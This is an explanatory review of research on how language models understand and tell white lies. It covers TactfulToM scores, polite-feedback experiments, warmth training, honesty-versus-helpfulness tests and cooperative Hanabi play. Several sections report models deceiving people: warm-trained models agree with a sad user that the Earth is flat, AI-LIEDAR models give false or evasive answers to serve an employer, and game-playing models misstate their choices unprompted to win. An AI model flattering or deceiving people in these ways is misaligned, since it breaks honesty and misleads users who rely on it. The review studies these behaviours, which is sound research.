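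These figures are averages of the published scores for the five classes, weighted by the number of conversations in each. The weights add up to 84 conversations rather than the dataset's 100 because some of the scores fit smaller counts. Every score for emotional soothing is a multiple of one seventh, which fits seven conversations rather than the dataset's 14, and the scores for hiding mistakes fit 16 rather than 25.

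People scored above 85% on all seven types of question they answered. The best models were far behind, especially when they had to both recognize the falsehood and pick the kind motive for the same lie. DeepSeek-V3 did best at this but scored below 50%. In its step-by-step runs, it recognized the falsehood 58% of the time and picked the right motive 75% of the time. If those results were independent, it would get both right about 44% of the time. People's separate scores on the two questions imply that they got both right at least 87% of the time.

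The human baseline is small, however. Twelve people (nine paid online workers and three graduate students) answered questions about 15 conversations, and each conversation received two or three sets of answers. The 92% score corresponds to 35 correct answers out of 38. People also had an advantage because they saw all the questions about a conversation together, while each model prompt contained only one. Someone who first believed Jamey's excuse would soon reach a question about why Jamey could get away with it.

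Liu and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o. Some of the low scores seem more likely to come from missing or unreadable answers than from poor reasoning. On the easiest question, which asks who discussed the real reason, GPT-4o was right in 83 of the 84 conversations and the reasoning model o1 in 56. In the conversations about emotional soothing, QwQ-32B got this question wrong every time and scored 0% on lie ability, yet it chose the right motive every time. A model that can explain a lie can surely tell who was talking.

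### Explaining a lie without options

The multiple-choice scores may overstate how well the models understand the lies, because the models only have to recognize the right motive among the options. Liu and colleagues therefore also had the models explain each lie in a sentence of their own. They matched each explanation to the closest multiple-choice option in three ways: comparing meanings with a small language model, counting shared words, and asking DeepSeek-V3 to judge.

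DeepSeek-V3 fell from 75% on multiple choice to 30%, 36% and 26% under the three methods. GPT-4o fell from 54% to 23%, 27% and 17%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out kind intentions without help.

But the published example has four options, so matching explanations at random would give about 25%. Scores this close to chance may mean that the matching does not work well. The results for Santa Claus and similar lies support this suspicion. GPT-4o chose the right motive in all nine of these conversations, but when it explained the lies in its own words, the comparison of meanings gave it zero out of nine. GPT-4o very likely can explain why parents tell children about Santa, but a short answer that mentions Santa, a child and Christmas could easily resemble a wrong option more than the right one. Nobody collected free answers from people, which would have shown how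 well the matching works on explanations known to be good.

### Santa Claus is easier than an excuse

The class of lie greatly affected scores. The next table gives the step-by-step scores of the two strongest non-reasoning models.

| Class (conversations scored) | GPT-4o: true? | GPT-4o: why? | DeepSeek-V3: true? | DeepSeek-V3: why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social evasion (36) | 72 | 25 | 44 | 50 |
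| Preserving imagination (9) | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Emotional soothing (7) | 86 | 0 | 71 | 100 |
| Building confidence (16) | 56 | 81 | 50 | 94 |
| Hiding a mistake (16) | 63 | 88 | 75 | 88 |

All eight models chose the right motive for every lie that preserved a child's imagination. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models use general knowledge as a shortcut. A model's training data includes the fact that Santa is not real and the reasons parents pretend he is, so the model does not have to work out who heard what. This shortcut doesn't work for an excuse about the weekend, because nothing in the training data could show whether Jamey has to work.

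TactfulToM also counts emotional soothing as easy, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini chose the wrong motive in all seven conversations, while every DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama model chose the right one in all seven. Seven independent questions would hardly ever produce such a clean split. The conversations are probably close variants of one another, so the test contains even fewer separate cases than the count of 84 suggests.

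Models had the most trouble identifying motives in the social evasion class. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o picked the right motive in only 11% of these conversations and Qwen2.5 in 8%. Random guessing would do better, so the models tended to choose a particular kind of wrong answer. They probably took the excuse at face value, which is one of the options for Jamey.

The models did the reverse with lies that build confidence, usually recognizing the motive but often calling the statement true. In one conversation, David and Ben agree that Lily struggles with music theory, and David adds that she could excel with some encouragement. Later they tell Lily that she is really talented. The answer key labels the statement a lie, but a person can be talented and still find theory difficult.

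### When the conversation hides the truth

Liu and colleagues also split the step-by-step results by level. The percentages are consistent with 34 conversations at level 1, 27 at level 2 and 23 at level 3.

| Model | Level | Was it true? | Why say it? | Second-order belief | Lie ability | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 79.4 | 55.9 | 69.0 | 51.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 70.4 | 59.3 | 73.6 | 63.1 | 7.4 |
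| GPT-4o | 3 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 71.5 | 47.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 79.4 | 88.2 | 62.6 | 66.0 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 64.6 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 34.8 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 39.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 recognized 27 of 34 lies when the conversation contradicted them, but only 8 of 23 (35%) when the motive was the only clue. This drop is too large to be chance in a small sample. A different mix of lies does not explain it either, because 35% is below the model's average in all five classes. Liu and colleagues conclude that models detect lies mainly by finding contradictions. That fits the data, although some of the drop may come from conversations like Jamey's, where the answer key is disputable. People did well on a sample that included all three levels, so they evidently treated most such statements as lies, but the other questions had given them a hint.

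The rise in DeepSeek-V3's last column is much weaker evidence. The model produced nine correct lists at both level 1 and level 3, and the percentage rose from 26% to 39% only because level 3 has fewer conversations. A difference of this size could easily be chance. The mix of lies also matters, because the conversations about building confidence all seem to be at levels 1 and 2, and DeepSeek-V3 got none of their 16 lists right. Without them, it got 14 of 45 lists right (31%) at the first two levels combined, compared with 39% at level 3.

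The lists are probably also easier at level 3. At the other levels the observer learns the truth, so the correct list has three names. At level 3 the observer doesn't learn it, so the list has only the liar and the accomplice. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that there is less to confuse the model when the truth never comes up.

### Do models fail to use what they know?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the gap between the first four types of question and the last two that models can track mental states but cannot apply that information to white lies. They also allow that the tracking itself may be superficial. The first conclusion resembles the SimpleToM result about Mary and the moldy chips.

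Some of the gap comes from the list format. A list is wrong if it has one name too many or too few, and instructions to reason step by step seem to have disrupted the models' lists. With them, Llama 3.3 got no detection lists right and only one right on each of the other two types of list, yet it answered 64% of the yes-or-no questions about detection correctly. It probably wrote out its reasoning where the scoring program expected only names. GPT-4o's fall from 33% to 7% on detection lists may have the same cause.

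The yes-or-no versions avoid this problem. The first column of the table below covers questions about who knew the real reason or the truth, and the second covers questions about who could tell whether the liar's statement was true. Guessing would score 50% on both.

| Model, without added step-by-step instructions | Who knew? | Who could tell? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 45 | 29 |
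| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 62 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66 | 47 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 69 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66 | 64 | 2 |

GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models show the gap, but it nearly disappears for Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues call the pattern consistent across all model families, which is true of the lists but hardly of these questions.

Even a large gap may come from failing to recognize the lie rather than from failing to apply beliefs. To identify who could see through Jamey's excuse, a model must first identify it as an excuse. A model that treats the excuse as true has no basis for leaving Pearl off the list, since Jamey has just told her about having to work. GPT-4o misjudged whether the statement was true in almost half of the conversations, and each of those mistakes could produce a wrong answer about detection. Scoring the detection question only where the model had recognized the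 lie would separate the two problems.

The models were not especially good at tracking beliefs either. GPT-4o scored 62% on the multiple-choice belief questions, compared with 88% for people. Liu and colleagues also tried a technique designed for Sally-Anne stories, in which the model begins its answer by putting itself in a character's position. GPT-4o's belief score rose to 64%, while its score on lie ability fell from 61% to 59%. If these models knew what everyone believed but failed to use it, a reminder should help a great deal, as it did in SimpleToM. TactfulToM has no comparable experiment, so its results are weaker evidence that models fail to use what they know. They show more clearly that the models of 2024 and early 2025 often missed a lie when nothing in the conversation contradicted it.

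### Other tests of white lies

Earlier, broader tests included white lies, but only as a small part. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers 31 abilities with 2,860 questions, of which Liu and colleagues count only 20 about white lies. Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote the stories themselves in Chinese to avoid familiar test material, then had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations.

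In one story, Mr. Zhao takes a business partner, Manager Wang, to an expensive restaurant. Wang shows great interest in a dish that is a little too salty, and Zhao immediately says that it tastes just right. The test asks whether Zhao told the truth and why he said it. The correct motive is politeness, and one of the wrong options is that he wants an advantage in future business. Many people would consider that option at least half right at a business dinner. The test has so few items on white lies that one disputed answer would change the score on them by five points. Across the eight main tasks, the best 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, compared with 85.4% for 20 graduate students.

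Scores are much higher on *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer test with more than 8,500 questions in Chinese and English, including 111 on white lies. It was run on 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. White lies belong to a group of tasks on non-literal language that also includes sarcasm, jokes and selfish lies. Most scores in this group were between 80% and 95%, and the strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% on the whole test.

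Both facts are compatible with TactfulToM's low scores. Short stories in Happé's tradition usually state the truth outright, as the line about the salty dish does. They resemble TactfulToM's level 1, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recognized 79% of the lies with step-by-step reasoning. The models also differ, since the newest ones with published TactfulToM scores are from early 2025. GPT-5.1 may have had some advantage on CogToM because it wrote most of the stories and proposed the answers. However, two human annotators independently agreed with its answers on 96% of the white-lie questions, and a final reviewer found fault with only about 1%.

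CogToM also gives some evidence against the idea that models reason well about knowledge but poorly about feelings. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about people who hide their emotions, but only 62% on a simpler task about whether someone can know about something they have not seen.

TactfulToM is only in English, and Liu and colleagues note that people in some cultures speak more indirectly, which could change how a reader recognizes a white lie. Tong and colleagues found that most models performed almost the same in Chinese and English, with recent ones doing slightly better in Chinese. But their English stories are translations of the Chinese ones, so both versions contain the same lies told for the same reasons. The comparison tests whether a model can read both languages, but not whether it would recognize a polite refusal that only makes sense in one of the two cultures.

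## Telling white lies: tests of polite feedback

In TactfulToM, the model explains a white lie that someone else has told. Tests of polite feedback have the model choose the words itself, usually on behalf of a speaker who has just heard a bad poem or tasted a bad cake. Most of these tests build on an experiment with people.

### Honest, kind, or seen to be both

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) gave 202 people in the United States short scenes. In one, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how good it was. Participants learned Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both. They then built her answer from two menus, one offering "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". When the poem was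 bad and Ann had both goals, participants favored answers such as "It wasn't terrible".

If the poem deserved no hearts, this answer is false, so it is a small white lie. It is also a strange one, since "terrible" would be more accurate and "amazing" more pleasant. The basic speaker model, which values only information, cannot account for it. Yoon and colleagues therefore give the speaker two more goals: to please the listener, and to look like someone who cares about both honesty and kindness. Ann, whose true opinion is s, chooses an answer u as follows:

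P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U)

U = a × ln Bob(s | u) + b × E(hearts | u) + c × ln Bob(φ | u) − cost(u)

Bob(s | u) is the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's true opinion after hearing her answer, and E(hearts | u) is the number of hearts he then expects. In the third term, which concerns Bob's opinion of Ann, φ is the balance between informing and pleasing that she wants him to see in her, from 0 (only pleasing) to 1 (only informing), and Bob(φ | u) is the probability he assigns to that balance. The weights a, b and c set how much each goal matters, and longer answers carry a larger penalty.

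Bob knows that people are sometimes just being nice. If Ann says "amazing", he cannot tell whether the poem is wonderful or she is being kind. If she says "terrible", he can be fairly sure that she means it.

Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts and Ann wants to be both honest and kind. The values in the three middle columns below are invented for illustration. The last column uses the weights that best fit the participants with both goals (a = 0.36, b = 0.11, c = 0.54) and ignores cost.

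| Ann's answer | Bob's probability of zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability that Ann is balancing both goals | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.64 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.40 | −0.86 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | −1.82 |

For the middle answer, the sum is 0.36 × ln 0.25 + 0.11 × 1.2 + 0.54 × ln 0.40 = −0.50 + 0.13 − 0.49 = −0.86. Ann would choose "It wasn't terrible" 54% of the time when α is 1 and 94% of the time when α is 4. She chooses it mainly because of the third term. Without that term, the weights that best fit the same participants are 0.54 for informing and 0.46 for pleasing. With those weights, "It was terrible" ranks first and "It wasn't terrible" ranks last.

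The real data showed a similar pattern. Only the version with all three goals reproduced people's preference for answers like "It wasn't terrible" about truly bad work. On a measure that penalizes extra flexibility, it explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version. The two were almost tied on a cruder measure, explaining 97% and 96% of the variation, so the evidence for the third goal comes mostly from how people talk about bad poems.

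The weight on appearances was the largest of the three under every set of instructions. Even for participants whose speaker only wanted to be accurate, it was 0.62, compared with 0.36 for informing and 0.02 for pleasing. These weights are not shares of a person's motivation, because the formula measures pleasing in hearts and the other two goals in log probabilities.

### Models choosing from the same menu

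Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, ran this experiment on 11 models. They used 13 kinds of performance, the four ratings and the three goals, and added scenes that stated no goal. Each model answered every scene 30 times. The table shows how closely some models' answers matched people's, where 1 means the same ranking of answers and 0 means no relation. The last column compares each model's answers without a stated goal to its answers under each goal.

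| Model | Match with people | Closest goal when none was stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.75 | Accurate (0.99) |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (2024) | 0.73 | Accurate (0.75) |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (2024) | 0.67 | Both (0.80) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.41 | Both (0.73) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024) | 0.17 | Both (0.87) |

The larger models generally did better, and the best also answered "wasn't terrible" about a worthless performance when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. The models' exact order depends on the measure. Llama 3.3 came closer than GPT-4o to the percentages of people who chose each answer, but its ranking of the answers was less similar to people's.

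The models usually gave the same answer to a scene every time, while people's answers varied. Giving the speaker different occupations, home cities and backgrounds did not change this. When the goal was only to be accurate about a poor performance, people often said "It was bad", while the models sometimes still softened the criticism. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless makes them polite even when being direct would be better.

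### Replies in their own words

People don't normally judge a poem by choosing from two menus, so a second experiment collected open-ended written replies to the same scenes from 156 people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 156 people then compared replies in pairs, using whatever criteria they chose.

Evaluators preferred the model's reply to the person's in 66% of comparisons. The advantage was largest, at 72%, when the goal was to be accurate, and smallest, at about 58%, when the scene included no goal. The models' replies were also more recognizably suited to the goal. Given two replies by models, one written for the stated goal and one for another goal, evaluators picked the right one 75% of the time, compared with about 66% for replies by people.

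Zhao and Hawkins admit that they cannot explain these preferences. Evaluators may have overlooked the goal and chosen whichever reply sounded nicer, but that doesn't fit well with the fact that the models' lead was largest on accurate feedback. The people who wrote the replies also had little reason to try hard, since Bob was not a real person.

The free replies also show how much the menus had shaped the earlier results. Only 35 of the 1,248 replies used a negated judgment such as "It wasn't terrible". The models often praised something and then suggested an improvement, which can be both kind and true but wasn't possible with the menu's eight phrases.

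The researchers also compared the replies using a distinction from linguistics between positive politeness, which builds closeness through compliments or signs of interest, for example, and negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener, often through hedges and indirect wording. People used less negative politeness as the performance improved, but the models kept hedging even when they praised work that deserved two or three hearts, especially when the goal was to be accurate. Someone who reads hedged praise such as "I thought this was perhaps quite strong" may conclude that the speaker has doubts.

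This difference is real but small. People and models were 0.023 apart on a scale from 0 (identical mixes of strategies) to 1 (mixes with nothing in common). Two other language models labeled the strategies, and people checked and corrected the labels. The experiment did not test whether listeners misunderstood the hedged praise. The evaluators' preferences had no clear connection with the strategies a reply used.

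### Kindness on request

Researchers can also use Yoon's formula to estimate the weights that would produce a model's answers. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Gemini Flash models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. They replaced the hearts with one to five stars, which are more common in online reviews.

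Without a stated goal, the versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on seeming informative than those that did not. A small amount of reasoning raised φ by about 0.23, and more reasoning did not raise it further. Instructions changed the models' weights in the same general direction as people's, but much more strongly.

When told to make someone feel good rather than inform them, all three model families put a high weight on appearances and low weights on informing and pleasing. People given a similar instruction put far more weight on pleasing than they otherwise did. Murthy and colleagues see the models' pattern as a sign of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But the models were following an instruction, so this is weak evidence of how they would answer an ordinary user. The weights are also a rough description, predicting new answers with an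 average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers can also train a model to be kinder. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what else this training changes. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer tone without changing its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024.

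The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average was 7.43 points, or about 60% more errors relative to the original models. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

What the user said about themselves made a difference too:

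| Situation | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is probably flat. The original model politely corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

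Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on curt, neutral versions of the replies to test whether any retraining would do the same damage. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Except for the smallest Llama, the warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so lost knowledge alone does not explain the damage. Asking an ordinary model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

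The extra errors with sad users look like white lies, since the model agrees with a falsehood when the truth might hurt. But the warm models were also worse at medical and trivia questions where nobody's feelings were at stake, and kindness toward the user cannot directly explain those errors. The models may have picked up other habits from human conversation along with the warm style, such as agreeing readily. Or, as the researchers acknowledge, the warm training replies may have differed from the cold ones in more than warmth. Either way, a developer who wants only a gentler tone may get a less accurate model.

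### Lies that serve another purpose

Two 2024 studies test how models weigh honesty against usefulness rather than kindness. In one, *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), models play a guide who helps tourists choose tasty mushrooms. Each color and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. If red is worth 0 and blue is worth −2, the guide can say "Red is +1", which is false but steers the tourist away from the blue mushroom. A true statement such as "Spots are +1" can still lead to a bad choice if the only spotted mushroom is blue.

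When the models could say anything about the mushrooms, writing out their reasoning first made several of them more likely to tell helpful falsehoods. On a scale from 0 (only honesty matters) to 1 (only helpfulness matters), the chat version of Llama 2 70B (2023) moved from 0.68 to 0.90. GPT-4 (2023) hardly moved and always told the truth. When the choice was between one given statement and silence, GPT-4 Turbo (2023) would not say anything false, however helpful, unless the instructions told it to value only helpfulness. People endorsed helpful falsehoods without being told to. Liu and colleagues count a statement as helpful if it improves the listener's decision, not if it pleases them, so the effect of reasoning here is compatible with the finding that reasoning made newer models seem more informative.

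*AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six models in 2,160 simulated conversations where telling the truth would make the model's goal harder to reach. The goals included selling a faulty product, protecting an organization's reputation and sparing someone's feelings. The falsehoods mostly serve whoever employs the model. GPT-4o (May 2024) was fully truthful in 41% of its conversations, evasive or selective in 53% and plainly false in 6%. For Llama 3 70B (2024), the figures were 7%, 63% and 30%.

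These rates come from conversations whose instructions deliberately gave the model a reason to lie. When Su and colleagues removed that reason from the scenes about material gain, GPT-4o's rate of full honesty rose from 37.5% to 70%. The results are least reliable for lies that spare feelings, because the automatic judge agreed with the human majority in only 75% of those conversations, compared with 90% of those about gain.

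*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tests whether models lie for their own gain when nothing in the instructions suggests it. Eighteen models played short games in which each of two players chooses A or B. In the main game, the model wins points if the choices match, and the opponent wins if they differ. The model chooses first and then sends the opponent a message. A model that has chosen A can write "I've decided to choose B". An opponent who believes this picks A to avoid a match, and the model wins.

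Every model misstated its choice in some conditions, and many did so more when it could help them. Eleven of the 18 gave more false messages in this competitive game than in one where all rewards were zero. Eleven also gave more false messages when the message came before the opponent's choice than when it came too late to matter. Only four models were significantly more honest in a cooperative game, where both players could earn the most points together, than in the competitive one. In the cooperative game, models often announced the choice that was best for both players and then took the safe one, which may have been self-protection.

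The reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small (both 2025) sent far more false messages in the competitive game than their ordinary versions. Reasoning training seems to matter, but the comparison does not prove it, because companies also train reasoning models differently in other ways. The sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced false messages in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B (2024) kept sending many. Unlike Werewolf, the game has no rule telling players to lie. It also has no listener whose feelings a lie could protect.

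### Separating kind lies from harmful ones

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, report that white lies and malicious lies can be adjusted separately, at least in Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a small model. They compared the numbers inside the model when it lied and when it told the truth. The average difference gives a direction, and adding or subtracting it while the model writes makes lying more or less likely. White lies and malicious lies had different directions, which suggests that they don't come from the same process inside the model.

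A developer might use this to suppress harmful lies without making a model less tactful. But the researchers mostly found their directions by telling the model to lie or to be honest. Lies that a model tells without being instructed to, as in the games above, may work differently.

### Should a model tell white lies at all?

Researchers who study politeness usually treat human behavior as the standard. Murthy and colleagues write that conversational systems should ideally balance competing values as sensitively as people do, and Yoon and colleagues hope their work will lead to machines with tact. People tell white lies, so a model that never told one would not meet this standard. It might also hurt users for no good reason, for example by criticizing a poem they wrote for a parent's funeral.

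The companies' published rules set a stricter standard. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids white lies, including claiming to love a gift one dislikes. Nora could not say "It's lovely" about the scarf under this rule. Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things compassionately, but it should generally avoid deliberate vagueness, which seems to rule out "It wasn't terrible" as well. The main reason is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more influential. Under OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, a model should give constructive criticism of users' work instead of handing out praise. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI also trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and their experiments suggest that these aims can conflict. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too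 flattering.

Yoon's formula gives another reason to avoid white lies. Praise is informative only if the listener believes the speaker would have criticized bad work. Once Bob knows that Ann calls every poem amazing, her praise tells him almost nothing, even when his poem really is amazing. A chatbot that flatters would make its praise less informative for everyone who uses it, while one person's white lies affect only that person's praise. The formula counts only how Bob feels right away, but if he is about to send his poems to a publisher, the accurate answer may be the kinder one. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest including the listener's future.

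A model that is strictly banned from making false statements can still flatter by praising a poem's one good line and saying nothing about the rest. Combining specific praise with a suggestion avoids most of this problem, and models from 2024 could already do this in their free replies.

The feedback tests cannot show whether a model obeys such a ban. In them, the model mostly predicts what Ann would say, and correctly predicting that Ann would lie is not lying. Anthropic's rule covers only what Claude sincerely asserts, so playing Ann in a story would not break it either. Murthy and colleagues had the model speak as itself in some versions of the scenes, but they averaged the main results over the versions. To test the rule, researchers would need to have users show a model their own bad poems, without mentioning a test or a goal, and then compare the model's answers with its private assessment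 of the poems.

The 66% preference for models' replies is also weaker evidence of what users want for themselves than it seems. Research published in 2026 by the psychologist Katarzyna Cantarero found that people judge kind liars favorably but mostly choose honest evaluators for themselves. The evaluators in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment judged what someone should say to Bob, and they might have chosen differently if the poem had been their own.

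## Cooperating with unseen cards: Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players depend on one another's messages for 60 turns or more, whereas in the feedback tests a model writes one reply that nobody has to act on. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because players have to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions throughout.

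### The rules

Two to five players build five fireworks, one each in red, yellow, green, white and blue, by playing the cards of each color in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Each player has five cards in games of two or three players, and four in larger games.

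On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a clue. The player names a color or a number and points to every card in one teammate's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight clue tokens.
- Discard a card and draw another. This recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its color needs, it joins the firework. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team has no lives left, when all the fireworks are complete, or one round after the deck runs out. The score is the sum of the highest card played in each color, so red 4, blue 3, green 5, yellow 2 and white 1 make 15. The maximum is 25, but some shuffles make it impossible. Discarding a color's only 5 limits that color to four points.

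### A green clue on the last turn

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of the final turn of a five-player game between language models. The fireworks stood at red 3, yellow 4, green 2, white 4 and blue 2. The previous player had just spent the team's only clue token on a green clue, which marked one of the last player's four cards.

The last player could work out which card it was by counting the green cards:

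| Green card | Copies | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | One played, two discarded |
| 2 | 2 | One played, one in a teammate's hand |
| 3 | 2 | One discarded, one missing |
| 4 | 2 | Both discarded |
| 5 | 1 | In a teammate's hand |

The marked card had to be the missing green 3, the next card the firework needed. The model played it, and the team finished with 16 points.

A player who had lost count could have reached the same answer by thinking about why the teammate gave the clue. The teammate could see the card and knew that only one turn was left. A clue at that point is useless unless it leads to a successful play, so the card was almost certainly playable. The pragmatic listener makes the same kind of inference about the friend with glasses.

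A clue can also mean "keep this card". Suppose the red firework is at 1 and Nora holds the last remaining red 3. Her partner, Sam, says "red" so that she won't throw it away. If Nora thinks he wants her to play the card, the team loses a life. Sam has to predict what Nora will think he meant, and Nora has to consider what Sam thinks she already knows. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) tests this skill on its own in single-turn Hanabi puzzles. In one, the model only has to work out what its partner knows. In another, the partner has clued a card that the model must not play yet, which requires second-order reasoning. A third looks similar but has no hidden meaning, to catch models that always assume there is one.

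Experienced players avoid much of this guesswork by agreeing on conventions. Regular players on hanab.live share a large collection called the H-Group conventions. Programs that train with copies of themselves develop their own conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called SPARTA averages 24.61 points this way.

### Three scaffolds

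Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They had presented an earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, at a workshop in 2025. Each team consisted of two to five copies of one model, and each model played ten fixed deals at each team size. A team that lost all its lives kept the points it had scored.

The researchers tested three versions of the scaffold, meaning the instructions, computed hints and memory given to the model. They named the versions after Sherlock Holmes characters.

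Watson gives the model the basic facts: the fireworks, tokens, lives, discards, visible hands, and what each player has learned directly from clues. Without the clue information, models kept repeating clues.

Sherlock adds information that the clues imply. For example, if a teammate points to one card and says "red", the player's other cards are not red. The game program keeps a list of the colors and numbers each card could still be. The instructions also include strategy advice and tell the model to calculate probabilities.

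Mycroft removes the computed lists and the information about what the other players have been told. On every turn, the model writes notes on what each player knows, which it receives on its next turn along with its previous move and reasons. The researchers chose notes because the full record of a game longer than 30 turns would not fit into the models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once.

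### How the models scored

With Watson, most of the reasoning models averaged above 13 points, including o3, o4-mini, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other models generally stayed below 10, and some of them had trouble with the rules. One played a green 5 when the green firework was at 2 and said this would raise the score by three.

Sherlock helped the reasoning models but hurt nearly all the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9, while o4-mini gained only 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points and the non-reasoning Grok-3 lost 3.9. Ramesh and colleagues found that these models followed simple instructions such as "always play the safe move" but became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities.

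The best teams scored about 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini had the highest averages with three players (18.0) and four players (17.4). Each average comes from only ten games, so a lead of a point or less is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

| Team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best language models with Sherlock (2025) | About 15 to 18 |
| Experienced people | About 18 to 23 |
| R3D2, two to four players (2025) | At least 20 |
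| R3D2, five players (2025) | About 18 |
| SPARTA | 24.6 |

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3D2, a program trained specifically for Hanabi that can play in teams of different sizes. The scores for R3D2, SPARTA and the language models all come from self-play.

The human figures come from 80,699 games recorded on BoardGameGeek, a website for board game hobbyists. The best language models scored at about the 25th percentile. Hobbyists who record their games are probably better than casual players, and they may not record their worst games. Players on hanab.live are stronger still. Dizdarević and colleagues published 3,079 games from that site, with average scores of 23.4 for two players and 23.3 for three. The lowest score was 13, although a game in that data counts as zero if the team loses all three lives, so either no team lost all three or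 someone had removed those games.

### Bookkeeping or social reasoning?

When models had to keep their own notes instead of using Sherlock's lists, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. o4-mini had gained only 0.6 points by moving from Watson to Sherlock, so it did about three points better with Watson's plain record of past clues than with its own notes.

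The notes were often wrong. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini score notes from five deals of the five-player game against the correct deductions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's own scored 0.25. In one of these games, o4-mini correctly noted on turn 10 that its first card was neither yellow nor a 2, but on turn 15 it listed both yellow and 2 as possible.

Besides that bookkeeping error, o4-mini made a more serious mistake on the same turn. One teammate held a playable blue 2 and knew it was blue, and another held a playable white 1 and knew it was white. o4-mini could have secured a certain point by pointing out the 2s to the first teammate or the 1s to the second. It had two clue tokens left, it could see both cards, and its notes listed both colors correctly. But it wrote that no clue would lead to a safe play, and it discarded a card.

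The teammate with the white 1, another copy of o4-mini, had also missed a chance to play it. Another player had pointed it out as the teammate's only white card when nobody had started the white firework, which was a strong hint to play it. The teammate gave somebody else a clue instead. A regular Hanabi player would probably have played the card. The researchers chose this turn to illustrate bad notes, so it doesn't show how often models miss hints, but better notes would not have prevented either mistake.

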